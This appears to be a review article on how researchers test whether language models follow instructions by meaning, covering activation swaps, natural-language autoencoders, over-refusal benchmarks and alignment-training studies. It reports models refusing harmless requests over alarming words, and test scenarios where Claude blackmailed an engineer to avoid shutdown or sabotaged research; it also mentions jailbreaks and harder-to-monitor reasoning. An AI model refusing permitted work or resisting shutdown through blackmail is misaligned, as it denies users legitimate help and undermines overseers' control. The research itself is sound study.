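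Muratore and Mathis give a similar example with multiple-choice questions. In one question, the four options are labelled X, C, P and A, and the second is right, so the answer is C. In another, the fourth option is right, and it is labelled D. If the copied part of the state carries the *position* of the right option, the answer to the first question should change from C to A. If it carries the letter, the answer should change to D.

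None of the three experiments on instructions, examples and robots meets all the conditions. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested rewordings, but not minimal pairs or a swap between two instructions. Cheng and Zhang swapped states between tasks, but their prompts had no instructions. Wulff and Cangelosi reversed single words, but had no correct movement to compare the results with.

### Objections to this kind of evidence

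Even a successful swap may work for the wrong reason. The colour instruction calls for an adjective and the flying instruction for "yes" or "no", so a state that carried only the form of the answer might be enough to turn "yes" into "pink". Joshi and colleagues point out that if two properties always change together in the data, no method can distinguish them. Their example is sentiment and topic, which Si and colleagues also had to separate, using a crossed test of GPT-3's outputs.

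A crossed test would help here too. "State whether the animal can fly" and "State whether the animal can swim" both require a "yes" or "no", but for a penguin the answers differ. If copying the model's internal state from the swimming instruction into its run on the flying instruction changes the answer from "no" to "yes", the form of the answer can't explain the change.

A swap can also create an effect that doesn't occur in normal use. Muratore and Mathis cite work by Makelov and colleagues showing that changing a selected part of a state can alter the output through a pathway unrelated to the feature the researchers had in mind. They also cite findings that the directions a probe uses to read a concept differ from those that change it. A tester who pushes the state along a direction found with a probe may therefore see little effect, even if the model uses the concept.

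Joshi and colleagues argue that a successful intervention supports a claim only about the prompts and the kind of change that the researchers tested. It doesn't rule out other mechanisms or show that this one works the same way on unfamiliar prompts. Their main example is the internal states linked to refusal, but the argument applies equally to the animal tasks. A state that controls the choice between two short instructions may have little effect on how a model handles a page of requirements.

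### Turning internal activity into text

Probes and swaps require a researcher to decide in advance what to look for. Newer tools instead describe a model's internal state in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one such tool, developed at Anthropic. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. One turns a state into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the state from that description alone.

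Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an introduction for general readers, gives the reason for this roundabout method. Nobody knows what a state really encodes, so nobody can check a description against the truth. Training therefore rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, measured as

share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt states / average squared distance of the states from their mean)

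A reconstruction that always gives the average state scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The tools in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one case, the researchers used the descriptions to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had picked up on slight, misleading cues that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

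Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool for something close to a swap. When Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the description of its state mentioned a rabbit, suggesting it had already planned the rhyme. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description and changed related words such as "carrot". They then rebuilt a state from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's state. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the change worked only about half the time. Researchers could test an instruction the same way, by changing "colour" to "flight" in the description and checking whether the answer changes from "pink" to "yes".

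The descriptions can also contain false statements. For a text about a historical dynasty, the tool might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually still fit the text's theme, and that claims which recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training goal. A description can identify a state and still be wrong about what the state does, just as a nickname can pick out the right person without describing them accurately. A good reconstruction score therefore can't show that a description is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) addresses the same problem by judging each claim in a description separately.

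More training doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that as training went on, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. They changed the training goal so that a description has to indicate the whole range of states it could fit, not just one. This slowed the growth in unsupported details without making the descriptions less useful.

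Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether these autoencoders could reveal knowledge a model hadn't expressed, show that a hint had misled it, or detect when it was making something up. Performance on every test improved early in training but declined on some tests with longer training. Several changes improved results overall and reduced false claims, including letting the autoencoder read several layers and tokens at once. This fits the patching experiments, in which a single state often held too little information.

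Other tools give shorter readings, such as a "lens" that lists the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that their new version of the lens finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions.

Anthropic now treats this kind of work as a practical need. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that its interpretability team had moved from trying to understand models completely to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become a less useful guide to what a model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder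 to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitoring tools that inspect a model's internal activity.

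## Broad instructions such as being honest or refusing harm

Testers have to ask people or other models whether a reply is honest or a request is harmful, because a program can't decide this the way it can count the words in a reply. People also disagree about many cases. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) mentions a question about staging a massacre for a TV show. The question is harmless if the user is making a TV show, but a developer might still want a model to refuse it, because otherwise anyone could get dangerous instructions by claiming to write fiction.

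Broad instructions also have more correlates to rule out. Harmful requests often contain alarming words or describe a familiar kind of scenario, and honest replies often have a cautious tone. A model could learn any of these instead of the rule.

Minimal pairs are still possible if the tester chooses cases that nobody disputes. For honesty, a user could ask a model to check one of these sentences:

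- The Danube flows into the Black Sea.
- The Danube flows into the Baltic Sea.

An honest model should confirm the accurate sentence and correct the mistaken one. A model that has linked honesty with caution may hedge about both, and one that has linked it with criticism may find fault with both. The tester could also add "I'm so proud of this essay" to each version to see whether the model still corrects the mistake when the user seems to want praise.

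### Harmless questions with alarming words

XSTest applies this method to refusals. It has 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also has 200 harmful questions made by slightly editing the harmless ones, for example by replacing the process with a person. A model that refuses whenever it sees "kill" fails on the harmless questions. The harmful ones are needed because a model that never refuses would otherwise pass.

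Three of the researchers graded the replies by hand because refusals take many forms. A program that looked for typical opening phrases counted "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" as a refusal. These were the results for the 2023 models, two of which the researchers tested with and without a system prompt (standing text that a developer places before the user's message).

| Model | Harmless, fully refused | Harmless, partly refused | Harmful, fully refused |
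|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% |

Mistral's near-perfect score on harmless questions means little, since it also answered most of the harmful ones. The safety prompt made it refuse more questions of both kinds.

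Röttger and colleagues attribute the unnecessary refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models react too strongly to certain words. Some replies complicate this explanation. When someone asked how to kill a character in the video game Call of Duty, Llama 2 replied that it couldn't help with killing in a video game or in real life, so it had evidently recognized that the question was about a game.

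A model could pass XSTest's paired prompts by refusing any prompt that contains both "kill" and "person". XSTest has few mildly worded harmful requests that would expose such a rule.

### Newer tests and single-word changes

Current models rarely fail XSTest. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models in August 2026 on XSTest's harmless questions, along with prompts labelled harmless in newer collections. The table shows how often each model refused, according to two graders from other companies.

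| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on its questions or similar ones. But the higher refusal rates on the newer collections don't prove that models still react to words rather than meaning, because some of those prompts may be closer to real harm.

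Some of what users experience as refusal comes from a separate filter rather than the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, a filter blocked another 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5. A tester who counted these blocks as refusals would overstate how often the model itself refuses.

Another successor, OverBench, contains 450,000 harmless prompts generated to target the weaknesses of particular models. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, did not examine justified refusals, so a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

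A tester can measure a word's effect directly by changing the word while keeping the request the same. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, did this with eight open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters. They replaced one alarming word with a milder synonym in harmless prompts that a model tended to refuse. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a neutral word changed the rate by at most 2 points.

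Replacing alarming words with milder synonyms also lowered refusal of harmful prompts, by 8 to 23 points. These models therefore depend partly on alarming words even when refusing is right. About a quarter of the harmful prompts had no milder word with the same meaning, so the alarming word can't be separated from the request's meaning in those prompts.

Zhang and colleagues relied on language models to judge whether each synonym preserved the meaning. Even a close synonym can slightly change what a user probably intends, so some of the drop may be a reasonable response to a milder request. The researchers also appended unrelated words to prompts, but those results are harder to interpret because when a model refused a harmless prompt that ended in an alarming word, it nearly always treated the word as part of the request.

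### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

A model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process might have misclassified the request as harmful, or it might have correctly classified it as harmless and refused because of the word "kill". Both errors produce the same reply, so telling them apart requires looking at the model's internal states.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared these states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which ends with the formatting that marks where the model's reply begins. The states clustered by whether the prompt was harmful at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model was about to refuse at the end of the input.

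The informative prompts were those where harmfulness and refusal did not match, such as harmless requests that the model refused. This was in effect a crossed test, and it showed that a model can internally treat a request as harmless and still refuse it.

Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction, which is the average state for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones, and a separate refusal direction. They added each direction to the model's states for harmless requests. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No".

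The unmodified model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". A push towards refusing should have favoured "No", so the change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement and doesn't just make it refuse.

The second result is less clear, because "No" is also a typical refusal word. The refusal direction might leave the judgement unchanged, or it might just make "No" more likely. In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by producing refusal words.

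If a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, a word such as "kill" can cause a refusal without changing the model's assessment of the request. The model would then represent the relevant meaning but fail to act on it. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, cause the opposite failure. Zhao and colleagues found that these weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

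This doesn't settle which error explains the results with synonyms. Zhang and colleagues measured states just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found information about refusal. Measuring the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction, before and after the alarming word is replaced, would show whether the model's assessment of harm also changes.

The right fix depends on which error occurred. More examples of harmless requests might help a model that misjudges them, but a model that already judges them correctly needs a closer link between its judgement and its reply. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method meant to create this link by coupling the two directions.

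### How training can tie a rule to the wrong cue

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 manipulative requests, each paired with a refusal. Its refusal rate on new manipulative requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, but it also refused 74.0% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 2.0%.

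Every training example ended in a refusal, so "refuse everything" fitted the data as well as "refuse political manipulation". The same training reduced unsafe replies on three general safety benchmarks from an average of 26.3% to 0.1%. The XSTest result shows that much of this improvement probably came from refusing nearly everything that looked dangerous, rather than from learning a general principle about harm from examples about politics.

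In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless political questions, each written as a counterpart to a harmful one. Refusal of new harmless questions fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusal of their harmful counterparts fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model could no longer use the topic to decide when to refuse, but it could still use other cues. For example, requests for manipulation may contain words such as "persuade" more often.

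In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant cues to training data for mathematics, questions about documents and instruction following. In one case, the preferred answers contained a date that had nothing to do with the question. Raising the share of examples with such a cue from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy, but in some cases it made little difference or helped.

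### Which of two coinciding features a model learns

Suppose a developer trains a model to hack when told to, but the instruction to hack appears only in cybersecurity challenges. The model may learn to hack whenever code looks like a challenge, regardless of the instruction. As with "summarise" and long articles, we can't tell from the training data which rule the model has learned.

In 2026, researchers studied this problem with 37 features of short texts, including language, tone, harmful advice and false statements. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to sort texts in which two of these features always appeared together. For example, one class contained Spanish texts with computer code and the other contained English prose. When they then tested the model on Spanish prose and English texts with code, it sorted them by language.

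They measured each contest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model gave to one feature's answer over the other's. A difference of 2.3 means odds of about 10 to 1. A single strength score for each feature predicted the results well:

average log-odds for A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The scores work like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game between them. When the researchers left a pair out of the calculation, the scores still predicted its winner 92.4% of the time.

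Lying, harmfulness and flattery were among the weakest features, while language was among the strongest. For instance, when false statements coincided with an emotional tone in training, the model sorted texts by tone, even if every sentence in an unemotional text was false. In a larger model with 27 billion parameters, harmfulness competed better with other features, but the other safety-related features improved less.

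The researchers also tried to make the model learn the weaker feature. It usually helped to name the feature in the prompt, for example by telling the model to sort texts by how many figures they contained. But naming the feature hardly affected probes trained on the model's internal states. A probe meant to detect dishonesty could therefore end up detecting tone, even if the developer had told the model what to look for.

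Adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, also helped. The model then handled the other one correctly in 69% of cases. The method usually failed when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 (odds of about 330,000 to 1), and most failures involved behaviours such as lying. For the hacking model, the equivalent would be to add challenges without the instruction to hack, then test the instruction somewhere that doesn't look like a challenge.

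Most of these experiments trained models to label texts rather than follow instructions. But in a smaller set of tests, models trained to behave differently on the two classes usually relied on the same feature as the labelling models. AI systems did most of the coding. The researcher who wrote up the work thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right.

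### Training on cases and training on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how well improvements in behaviour carry over to new situations. They tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. In others, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

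They trained copies of the model on different data and repeated the tests:

| Added training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set with such reasons | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The model behaved well in every example in both small sets of dilemmas, so the drop from 15% to 3% must have come from how the replies were written. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing the action. The reasons may work partly like naming the intended feature in the labelling experiments, because they specify which aspect of the situation matters.

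Training on dilemmas that resembled the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Training on the advice data worked better in these audits, although that data consisted only of conversations in which a user had to make the difficult choice. It also used about 28 times less text than the larger set of dilemmas.

In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), combined with fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the model couldn't have copied the right action from a matching case.

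Some of the original misbehaviour may have come from a correlate in the safety training. Nearly all of that training had used ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the model had tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied system prompts to some of the training chats, without changing the users' requests, and behaviour on the tests improved faster. The model had apparently tied some of its good behaviour to the chat setting.

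### What else could explain the improvement

The results are good evidence that some training carries over, but they don't show that the model now acts on the meaning of an instruction to behave ethically. The quality of the replies is one alternative explanation. In the last step of preparing the advice data, a Claude model rewrote each reply to fit the constitution. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, so advice about dilemmas wasn't enough by itself. The rewriting could have changed the replies' reasoning, tone and level of detail, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

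The model may also have learned a better role to imitate. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the dilemmas as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters often do in fiction. If so, the new stories may have replaced one learned expectation of how an AI acts with another. Two of their results fit this explanation. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, although the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong. After training on the constitution, models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

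A model might also be acting out of general caution, as the 74% refusal rate on XSTest shows. A minimal pair of dilemmas could test for this. In the first, the model could use evidence of an engineer's misconduct to avoid being shut down. In the second, it would be instructed to send such evidence to a named ethics officer. A model that understood the principle would send the evidence only in the second, while a merely cautious model would do nothing in either.

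It is also uncertain how long such improvements last. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, they survived further training that rewarded harmless behaviour. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which describes a related project, cautions that its audits are only proxies for real misbehaviour and that it did not test whether gains survive extensive reward training on other tasks.

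In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which some training generalized but training on test-like dilemmas did not. Those experiments used older and mostly smaller models, and tested even the successful methods on a limited set of situations.
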